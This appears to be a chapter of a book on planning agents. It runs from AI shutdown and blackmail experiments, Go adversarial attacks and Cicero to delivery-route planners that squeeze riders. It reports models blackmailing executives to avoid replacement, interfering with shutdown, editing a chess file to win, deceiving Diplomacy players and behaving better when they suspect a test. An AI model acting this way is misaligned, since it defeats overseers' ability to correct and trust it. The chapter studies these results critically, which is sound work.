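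In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested how AI models respond when they are about to be replaced. They placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm, each as an assistant with access to email. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that the same executive had a personal secret. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the secret to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

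The models made no threats in the control runs, where they faced no replacement and the firm's plans did not conflict with their assigned goal. Either a conflict or a planned replacement could be enough to produce them. Explicit instructions not to make threats reduced the rate in one test from 96% to 37%. Anthropic had built the scenario so that harmful action was almost the only way for the model to achieve its aims, and the company knew of no such behaviour in real use.

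One result fits the theory of instrumental goals poorly. In a similar test, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the model made threats in 84% of runs even when it read in the emails that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. An agent that cared only about its goal should have welcomed such a successor, as the agent with the switch would. The model may have been imitating the many stories in its training text in which a machine fights to survive, or treating the planted secret as a hint about what to do next.

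### Did the prompts produce the behaviour?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) argued that the maths experiment measured confusion. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, but not which instruction mattered more. When they rewrote the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference they had observed in Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stopped. In Palisade's later runs with clearer wording, interference also became less common, but some models still interfered.

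In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming AI more broadly. They compared it with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for clear hypotheses, proper control conditions and less talk of what a model "wants". Lynch and colleagues did use controls, but people often retell their result as proof that AI systems want to survive, and the objection applies to that claim.

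The prompts clearly matter, which weakens the claim that these models have a stable drive to keep running, since one additional sentence would hardly remove such a drive. This does less to reassure an operator, because people often give conflicting instructions. An off switch should work in an emergency even if the operator hasn't thought about the wording or an earlier instruction told the machine to finish the job.

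Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real. It made threats in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. A low rate of threats in a test may therefore mean that the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model almost never behaved badly in such scenarios but often said that it seemed to be in a test.

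Neither main experiment varied how far ahead the model's task extended, though the argument about horizons implies that this should matter. The maths problems would have ended within minutes. The results are evidence that models will sometimes remove an obstacle to their current task, but they provide little evidence on whether a longer horizon makes this more common. Palisade found something similar in 2026 with a language model controlling a robot dog on a short patrol. After a person pressed a shutdown button, the model altered the program behind the button in 52 of 100 simulated runs and in 3 of 10 runs with the actual robot.

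### Training for obedience has a cost

Training can influence how these models respond to human control. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained versions of several models on three sets of written principles. The "virtuous" set, based on Aristotle's ethics, encouraged honesty, justice, autonomy and self-worth. The "subordinate" set required the model to accept goals and limits from people, and a generic set called for it to be helpful and harmless. The researchers then tested what the models said about topics such as being monitored or gaining power, and how the models acted in simulated tasks.

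As training on the virtuous principles increased, the models endorsed and showed more behaviour that would be dangerous in a very capable system, including standing their ground against people and seeking power. The subordinate models did this least, but they were also the most willing to help users with harmful requests, such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. The virtuous models were especially good at refusing these requests.

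Some versions were trained on example answers about power and self-improvement, so it is unsurprising that they later gave similar answers. Others were trained only on ordinary safety questions, such as how to respond to someone who wants to steal a wallet. Del Pinal and colleagues ran the main experiments on a small model with 7 billion parameters and reproduced the main findings on two larger ones.

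Planning agents plausibly face the trade-off too. An agent that always accepts correction is easy to stop, but it also accepts correction from a thief who has taken over its controls. If it instead checks whether an order is legitimate, it can refuse the thief, but it may also refuse its owner when the check goes wrong.

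## Planning against opponents in games

The lifting bridge goes up one time in ten whatever the van does, so the van can average over the two cases. A thief who wants the van's parcels, however, studies its habits and waits wherever it is easiest to rob. Researchers worked out how to plan against such opponents mainly by writing programs for board games.

### Minimax

Suppose a player has to choose between two moves. The bold move wins against nine of the opponent's ten possible replies and loses to the tenth. The quiet move leads to a draw whatever the opponent does. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the bold move is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 against an opponent who replies at random. An agent that treated the opponent's reply as a chance event would therefore play it. But a good opponent will find the tenth reply, which makes the bold move worth −1 and the quiet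 move better.

Minimax is the rule that follows from this. It replaces the average in the Bellman equation with the opponent's best choice:

V(s) = max V(s′) when it is the agent's turn
V(s) = min V(s′) when it is the opponent's turn

Here s′ ranges over the positions that one move can produce. In noughts and crosses, a program can work backwards from every finished game. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so no program can do that. Conventional chess programs such as Stockfish look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach with a formula that weighs things like pieces and king safety. They also use alpha-beta pruning, which skips the remaining replies to a move once the program has found one that refutes it.

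The scores are estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies again. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that minimax carries the largest errors up to the final decision, because each max and min selects an extreme value. Their program, AlphaZero, averages the scores instead, so many of the errors cancel out.

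### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network learned to do this by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules.

To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats a short procedure many times (800 times per move in training). Each round starts at the current position and follows moves the search has already considered until it reaches a new position. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search adds the estimate to the running average of every move along the way. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of

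Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is how often the search has tried all the moves from that position together. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The later MuZero paper gives the full formula, in which c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with N.

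Suppose the search has run 100 rounds from a position with three possible moves, and values range from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Move | Q | P | n | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.6 | 70 | 1.25 × 0.6 × 10 / 71 = 0.106 | 0.626 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 25 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 10 / 26 = 0.144 | 0.644 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.25 × 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.208 | 0.608 |

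Move A has the best average, but the search tries B next because it has tried B less often. If this round ends in a position that the network values at only 0.1, B's average drops to 0.485 and its total to 0.624, so the search returns to A. When the rounds run out, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most, which here is A.

On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. Strong replies therefore get most of the visits and lower the average value of the move that allowed them. With enough rounds, the result approaches the minimax value.

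In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### What MuZero changed

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to determine which position follows a move, which moves are legal and when the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces these rules in the search with a learned world model. MuZero is still given the legal moves in the current position, but it relies on its own predictions when it looks ahead.

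The model predicts only what the search needs, which is the reward, the probable next move and the eventual result. It does not predict what the board will look like. It represents a position as a set of numbers with no fixed meaning, so an engineer can check whether the predicted winner was right but cannot simply read off the position being searched, as one could with AlphaZero.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, where planners had done badly. In Go it kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times the search used in training. In the Atari games, extra search stopped helping after about 100 rounds per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model is less accurate there. That explanation fits the general pattern that more search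 helps little once the model's errors dominate.

### Should anyone oversee a program that only plays?

Game-playing programs arguably pose little risk. In chess, AlphaZero can only choose among 4,672 possible moves. It cannot speak, spend money or touch another computer, and the worst it can do is lose. It also has no way to represent its off switch, so the argument about instrumental goals does not apply. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well and that DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The EU AI Act accordingly imposes almost no requirements on such programs.

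However, the planning method can be used outside games even if the trained network can't. Schrittwieser and colleagues present MuZero as a step towards planning in areas with no perfect simulator, such as robotics and industrial control, and DeepMind has since used it to compress videos for YouTube. Games are also where researchers can most easily measure a planner's weaknesses, since they can play thousands of matches without hurting anybody. A weakness found in a game is a reason to look for the same weakness in planners whose mistakes could do more harm.

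I think the first argument is right about the chess program on a phone, since requiring its publisher to file risk assessments would protect nobody. The second argument is about what people should check before using similar planners elsewhere, and its strength depends on what we have learned from the games.

### Beating the Go programs

KataGo is an AlphaZero-style Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and, when looking ahead, predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network. It could run the network but had no access to its weights.

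The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early while behind on points. This won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule, a new, more effective attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

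More search reduced the damage without preventing it.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. At 4,096 positions KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at ten million it needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Search helps only to a limited extent because the same network that misjudges the ring also guides which lines the search explores.

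The attacking program plays badly and loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but using the trick took very little once it was known. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have since repeated the attack on several Go programs.

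A planner that searches its own model may run into the model's mistakes by accident, as in the optimizer's curse, but an opponent looks for them on purpose and steers the game towards them.

### Attempts to defend them

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games against a version searching 4,096 positions per move.

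In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), a team that includes several of the same researchers, tested this defence and two others. For one, they alternated between training the defender against the attacker and the attacker against the defender for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old design. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

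| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prepared positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on prepared positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the top row used a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for nothing. All the others used some version of the ring. A human player can see that these versions are the same trap and avoid them all, while the programs seem to have learned each one separately. In the comments on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer agrees that two of the newer attacks are still ring attacks and cautions against reading much into which version a particular attacker happens to find.

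The defences did work almost perfectly against any attack the program had already met, took little computing, and made new attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think a program trained on a large enough collection of attacks might become safe, but in their contest finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

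Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. It is at least as plausible that they are less vulnerable than other planners, since Go has fixed rules and perfect information, and the programs are far better than their opponents on average. People put much less effort into tricking driverless delivery vans, but they might try harder if the cargo were worth stealing. A safety record based on average performance, such as the crash rates of driverless cars, reflects conditions in which nobody is searching for the planner's worst case.

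### Chess with access to the files

The Go attackers won by legal moves, but in 2025 Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the shutdown experiments, reported on language models that won at chess by other means. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told each model to win against Stockfish and gave it a command line on the computer that ran the game. The models had almost no chance of beating Stockfish fairly.

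Some models playing chess against the Stockfish engine cheated by editing the text file that stored the position. When a model replaced the position with one in which it was winning, Stockfish resigned. According to Time magazine, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Older models such as GPT-4o tried to cheat only after the researchers hinted that ordinary play would fail. In a revised version of the paper, Palisade reported the same behaviour from OpenAI's newer o3.

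The instruction was to win, with no mention of the rules, so this is a familiar kind of specification gaming, and explicitly requiring legal moves would probably have prevented much of it. The figures are also hard to reproduce. Palisade saw o1-preview's gaming rate drop during the study and suspected that OpenAI had changed the model.

AlphaZero could not cheat because it could only make chess moves, so a better character would not have made it safer. The language model could enter any command at a command line. The list of actions a game-playing agent can take is a better guide to how much oversight it needs than the game it plays.

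### Cicero and the promise to England

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. They are free to break their promises. In 2022 Meta's researchers published a program called Cicero that played the game by exchanging messages with people. It played 40 games anonymously in an online league, scored more than twice the average of its human opponents, and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

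Cicero combined a planning algorithm with a language model. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, chose its own orders, and passed the intended moves to the language model, which wrote messages to fit them. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) stress in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that Cicero's core planning ability came from the planning algorithm and not from the language model alone.

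Meta described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (2023), using Meta's own game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that England had been fooled. On another occasion, after being offline for ten minutes, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

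Meta's defence holds for many of Cicero's broken promises. Cicero's messages matched the moves it intended when it wrote them, but it replanned every turn and could later find a better move, and its objective did not reward keeping promises. Breaking a promise this way is different from lying. The defence fails for the promise to England if Park and colleagues read the records correctly, because Cicero had already made its agreement with Germany. The message about a girlfriend served no plan, and the language model was most likely imitating how people in its training data excuse an absence.

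Wongkamjorn and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen further games between people and Cicero. They concluded that Cicero wins through strategy and is rather poor at deceiving and persuading. So although Cicero did mislead people, that probably isn't why it won.

Bluffing is part of Diplomacy, and losing to Cicero harmed no one. Meta told the press in 2024 that Cicero was purely a research project. A negotiating agent with the same structure is a concern when it handles real purchases. If its objective counts only the final deal, it has no penalty for misleading the other side. Suppliers in Vending-Bench were misled in this way.

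### Simulated wars

Armed forces have begun to try language models for planning. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which the US Department of Defense gave five models a simulated conflict, and an Air Force colonel who took part said the military could use such a system very soon. Rivera and colleagues built their own wargame, in which eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, acted over 14 turns. Each turn, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another language model described the consequences. The team tested five models in a neutral scenario, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

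All five models escalated in some form, most of them even in the neutral scenario, and sudden increases in escalation were hard to predict. The models tended to enter arms races and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. They included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now long outdated.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Pairs of models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, without knowing the opponent's choice. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was a small chance that an accident would make a chosen action more violent, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

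No model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down.

The result most relevant to planning concerns deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against the other models but six of its eight games with a time limit. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games and a third of those with a deadline. Payne describes one of the models as passive without a deadline and willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. The sample is tiny, but the direction of the results fits the theory, since an agent that knows the game ends on a certain turn has no reason to protect its position after that turn.

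There are good reasons to doubt that these games represent a real crisis well. Every one of Payne's games ended with a winner, 86% of them by knockout, so withdrawing was mostly a way of losing. Players could also announce one thing and do another, so some deception was to be expected. This makes Payne's finding that the models deceive "spontaneously" less striking. Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably shaped the results. They also note that older computer-run wargames without language models led to more nuclear use than games played by people. Some of the escalation may therefore come from the format.

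Neither study had people play the same game, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models' choices with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and their choices changed a good deal with the wording of the scenario.

We can't use these experiments to estimate how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike. They are more useful for comparing conditions within the same game, where a deadline or a change in the description can reverse what a model does. That is a problem for anybody who wants to use such a system. Keeping a person in charge of the decision helps only if that person has the time and confidence to disagree. Rivera and colleagues expect that officers facing too much information may come to follow a model's advice with little thought, which would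 leave the model in charge in practice.

### Games that plan against the player

In all these cases, any people at risk were outside the game. Commercial games and gambling products, however, can harm their players, and the company may be the planner.

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), by Xue and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts, describes a planner that sets the difficulty of each level to keep the player playing as long as possible. It represents the player's progress as a map of states, such as being on the third attempt at level 12, with a probability of moving to each next state or giving up. In live games, the system increased engagement by up to 9% and had no noticeable effect on spending. Another paper from the company, on choosing opponents for players so that they don't quit, mentions that the same method could maximise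 spending.

Giving players an easier level after several failures does little harm, and many would welcome it. A product does harm when it takes money from players who can't stop. Muggleton and colleagues (2021) studied the records of up to 6.5 million customers of a British bank and found that the heaviest gamblers had more financial trouble and were 37% more likely to die during the study period than people who did not gamble. This is an association, and some of these people may have been unwell or in difficulty before they gambled.

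Video games come close to gambling when they sell loot boxes, which contain random prizes. Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 players and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Close and colleagues (2021) combined several surveys and estimated that the top 5% of buyers bring in about half of loot box revenue, and that nearly a third of this group are problem gamblers. We can't tell from these surveys whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them, but a company that profits has a similar responsibility in either case.

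Those last figures matter because a planner that maximises revenue from loot boxes counts the heavy spender's money as success. An engineer who noticed that the courier's objective left out the school could add it, but here the harm is part of what the planner maximises. The planner would learn to keep such people playing because they bring in the most, even if it had no representation of addiction. Its designers could add a penalty for signs of distress, such as sudden large losses at night, since the data that predict spending also reveal those signs. But the penalty would reduce the revenue that the planner was built to raise.

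The evidence lacks a study that compares an adaptive product with a fixed one and measures harm to the players. Fixed designs already do plenty of damage. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million to settle US charges that it had tricked players into purchases, partly through a confusing button layout that let a single press spend money. The layout did not involve a planner. Regulators could act because they looked at what happened to the players, and the same test would also work for an adaptive system.

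## Planning deliveries, warehouses and supply chains

An agent that plans deliveries also plans couriers' working days. Couriers who ignore its instructions may lose pay or their jobs, whereas a game player can, at least in principle, quit the game.

### What a route planner minimises

The courier's van has so far carried one parcel. A real depot sends out many vans with hundreds of parcels, and its planner decides which van takes which parcels and in what order. Customers may also have time windows, such as between ten and eleven o'clock. The usual objective adds a penalty for lateness to the cost of travel, and the planner looks for the routes with the smallest total:

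Σ cᵢⱼ + β × Σ max(0, aⱼ − lⱼ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the cost of driving from stop i to stop j, and the first sum covers every leg that a van drives. In the second sum, aⱼ is the time a van reaches stop j, lⱼ is the end of that customer's delivery window, and β is the penalty for each minute of lateness, with no penalty for an early delivery.

Food-delivery platforms have a similar problem, with riders on electric scooters instead of vans. Mao et al. (2025), in *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform*, note that research on assigning meal orders has mostly minimised delivery time or delay. Meituan, the largest such platform in China, described its own system similarly in May 2026, saying that it considers how well an order fits a rider's route and how likely the rider is to be late (etnet, *美團、攜程等平台承諾持續優化算法機制並保持透明度，包括展示價格變動原因等*, 2026).

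Neither sum mentions the driver, who enters the calculation only through the arrival times:

aⱼ = aᵢ + sᵢ + dᵢⱼ / v

A van reaches stop i at time aᵢ and stays for the service time sᵢ while the driver parks, finds the door and hands over the parcel. It then travels the distance dᵢⱼ to the next stop at speed v. The planner's model represents the driver only as a speed and a service time. People estimate both, usually from records of earlier deliveries, and the planner treats the estimates as fixed, like the distances.

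Suppose a driver works 480 minutes a day, and each parcel takes 4 minutes of driving and 4 minutes at the door. The planner can fit in 60 parcels. If somebody changes the time at the door to 3.5 minutes in the software, the planner can fit in 64, and the cost per parcel goes down. A driver who still needs 4 minutes at each door will finish 32 minutes late, or will run, skip lunch or park wherever is quickest. The objective has no term for any of this, just as it had none for the school. An engineer who checked the search would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the 3.5-minute figure.

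Planners do this arithmetic on a scale that no human dispatcher could match. Meituan usually gives a rider three to five orders at a time. Five orders mean ten tasks, a pickup and a delivery for each, and there are 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 ways to arrange them so that every pickup comes before its delivery. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published a six-month investigation of food delivery. The English translation by Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about labour in China, gives the number of routes as 11,000, probably a slip for 110,000. It also reports that the system can assign 10,000 orders to 10,000 riders in one second.

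### What planning saves

An early success was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which the US armed forces introduced in 1991 to schedule the transport of people and supplies. It could evaluate a plan quickly enough for staff to try several and revise them, and it found solutions that surprised many military planners. According to a common estimate, by 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI in the previous 30 years. DART supported the staff's decisions, so they could still reject a bad plan.

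Commercial figures come mostly from the companies themselves. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that improvements to their planner let four riders do the work of five. Huanqiu's *中物联2026即时物流报告* (2026) describes an industry report that credits AI planning at Taobao Flash Shopping, Alibaba's delivery service, with taking five minutes off the average order.

A delivery company's cost per order can fall because routes get shorter, which saves time and leaves nobody worse off, or because four riders work harder to do what five did before. The magazine Renwu reports that Meituan's cost per order fell by 0.12 yuan between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019, saving 300 million yuan on the later quarter's 2.5 billion orders. The figure doesn't separate the two kinds of saving, and riders told Renwu that their pay had gone down.

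### How targets tighten

Estimates of riders' speed are based on the previous month's deliveries, which depend on the targets riders were given. Suppose a platform allows 40 minutes for a 4 km delivery and sets each month's window at 95% of the previous month's average time. If riders keep meeting the window exactly, it shrinks to 40 × 0.95⁵, or about 31 minutes, after five months.

Riders can't speed up the kitchen or the lift. If these take 24 minutes of every delivery, riders can only save time on the road.

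| Month | Window | Time left for riding | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 minutes | 16 minutes | 15 km/h |
| 1 | 38 minutes | 14 minutes | 17 km/h |
| 2 | 36.1 minutes | 12.1 minutes | 20 km/h |
| 3 | 34.3 minutes | 10.3 minutes | 23 km/h |
| 4 | 32.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 28 km/h |
| 5 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes | 35 km/h |

The window has shrunk by 23%, but the rider has to go more than twice as fast. Since 2019 a Chinese standard has limited electric scooters to 25 km/h, so from the fourth month nobody could meet this target on a legal scooter.

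The window stops shrinking only when riders start to miss it. If their fastest possible average is 33 minutes, the window settles at 95% of that, or 31.35 minutes, and the average rider is late every month from then on.

Riders who break the law make the window shrink faster for everyone else. If three in ten ride against the traffic and take 30 minutes while the rest take 40, the average is 37 minutes and the next window, set 5% lower, is about 35. The law-abiding riders are then late. If the platform left the illegal trips out of its average, the next window would be 38 minutes. That would remove the reward for riding dangerously, but the window would still shrink by 5%.

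Factories tightened targets in the same way long before they had computers, when managers timed work with stopwatches. A planner adds to the pressure because, whenever the expected time for a delivery goes down, it can find another order to fill the time saved.

### Delivery riders in China

The riders Renwu interviewed described something close to this loop. A former Meituan station manager said that the maximum time allowed for a 3 km delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Caixin Global (2020) reported that riders raced to meet their time targets and then found them shorter the next time.

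The platforms kept the details of their algorithms secret, so the best evidence for the loop came later, from a regulator. In May 2025 the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), a reply to a member of the city's congress, addressed public concern that traffic violations kept shortening estimated delivery times. It reported that the platforms had removed orders with implausibly short times or traffic violations from their algorithms' data, so those orders must have been in the data before. The reply doesn't state how much they had shortened the estimates.

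The evidence on injuries is less precise. Shanghai's traffic police counted roughly one delivery rider killed or injured every two days in the first half of 2017, and in 2018 Chengdu's police recorded 196 accidents involving riders, with 155 people killed or injured. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who has interviewed nearly a hundred riders, considers shorter time limits the most important cause. The police counts alone aren't enough to confirm this, because the number of riders was also growing and Renwu gives no rate per order or per kilometre. Investigators of the Uber crash could trace the software's predictions second by second, but nothing comparable exists for these accidents.

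Riders' accounts of their own choices are better evidence. One in Shanghai estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law. Another rode against traffic on almost every trip and thought it saved him five minutes each time. A freelance rider lost half the fee for being even one minute late.

Some routes were dangerous. A rider in Guizhou showed Renwu a screenshot in which Meituan's app directed him to ride against the traffic for nearly 2 km. A video blogger who worked as a rider for a few days found that the app was giving her the shortest walking route, which ignored the direction of traffic, and calculating her delivery time from it. The planner's role in these routes is documented, but its contribution to casualties is a plausible inference.

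Managers sometimes pushed riders harder than the software did. At one Meituan station, the system stopped assigning orders to a rider who already had 12. In bad weather, the station manager could move orders by hand, and a single rider might then have as many as 26. A supervisor at Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, told Renwu that such intervention was meant to make every rider work at the limit.

Both companies replied within a day or so of the article. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five or ten minutes longer, which many people criticised for shifting responsibility to customers. It also promised not to penalise riders with good records for lateness. Sixth Tone reported that Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer so that riders could slow down in traffic, and Bluetooth helmets to keep their hands free.

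### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since focused on the numbers the planner uses to model riders. Under a national standard published in December 2025, platforms should calculate delivery times using an average speed of no more than 15 km/h. Guidance issued by a Shanghai trade association in 2023 gives riders at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 km and at least 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5 km. The 40-minute window in the example would therefore have been too short from the start. A fixed minimum is also the simplest way to stop the loop, because it doesn't depend on riders' past speeds.

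These rules have limited force. The national standard is only a recommendation, and no national or local law sets a minimum delivery time, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026). The regulator says the main platforms in Shanghai do apply the 30-minute minimum. Taobao Flash Shopping, into which Alibaba has merged Ele.me, logs riders out for 20 minutes after 11 hours of continuous work, and Meituan makes them stop after 12 hours in total.

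In August 2026 the platforms began extending riders' delivery deadlines by the time they spend waiting at red lights. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that Meituan used to estimate this time from past data and now combines the rider's position with live signals from the traffic authorities. Riders therefore no longer gain delivery time by running a red light. Meituan expected the scheme to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year.

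Meituan announced in August 2025 that it would end fines for late deliveries by the end of that year, and Chinese trade unions later reported that both it and Taobao Flash Shopping had abolished them. According to City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders*, late riders now lose points instead. Taobao riders with low scores get longer and less desirable trips, and Meituan riders who fall below a threshold have to take training or stop work for a time. Riders who lose good orders earn less, so they still have an incentive to hurry, though it is probably weaker than when being one minute late cost them half the fee.

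Meituan also gives riders a safety score, which the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026) describes as the main rating that affects who gets orders. Violations and accidents lower the score, which rewards careful riding but also gives riders a reason not to report minor crashes. The best test of the reforms would be accident rates per kilometre before and after them, but the regulator's letters don't include any.

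### Foodinho's riders

Foodinho, which belongs to the Spanish delivery company Glovo, manages riders in Italy through an app that assigns their orders and rates their work. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, when the company had about 19,000 riders, according to PYMNTS (2021). JD Supra reports that the Garante fined the company because it had not properly explained how its system managed orders, had not ensured that the algorithm rated riders accurately, and had given riders no way to challenge the system's decisions or have a person review them.

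The authority opened a second investigation on its own initiative after a rider died while making a delivery. Garante Privacy (2024) records inspections in December 2022 and early 2023, and another in July 2023 after a complaint about the riders' data. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. Eurofound (2024) reports that the company had continued several of the practices behind the first fine, and that riders whose accounts it blocked or deactivated received only standardised messages. The breaches that Enforcement Tracker lists include one of Article 22(3) of the EU's data protection law, which requires companies to let people contest certain automated decisions and ask for human review.

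Foodinho said the changes the authority ordered were technically complex and asked for more time. It got 90 more days, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Correcting a planner's objective can be quick, but Foodinho had to rebuild how riders get explanations and appeals, which it had not built in from the start.

The harm to rights is well established, since an authority inspected the company twice and found breaches each time. Automated order assignment and rating clearly played a part, but it is much less clear whether planning did. A fixed rule that blocked every rider below a certain rating would have violated the same rights, and the authority didn't need to determine whether the software compared possible futures.

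### Amazon's warehouses

Software can also plan warehouse work, deciding which item a worker should pick next and how long it should take. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, which attributes Amazon's injuries to what it calls an obsession with speed. The report found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, according to Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024).

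Comparing Amazon with other companies can't isolate the effect of speed on injuries, since its warehouses may differ from theirs in many other ways. Stronger evidence comes from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study begun in 2020 and described in ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. During the pandemic, Amazon had temporarily given workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed its speed requirements. The study found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and recommended making them permanent. Managers refused, saying that this might reduce productivity.

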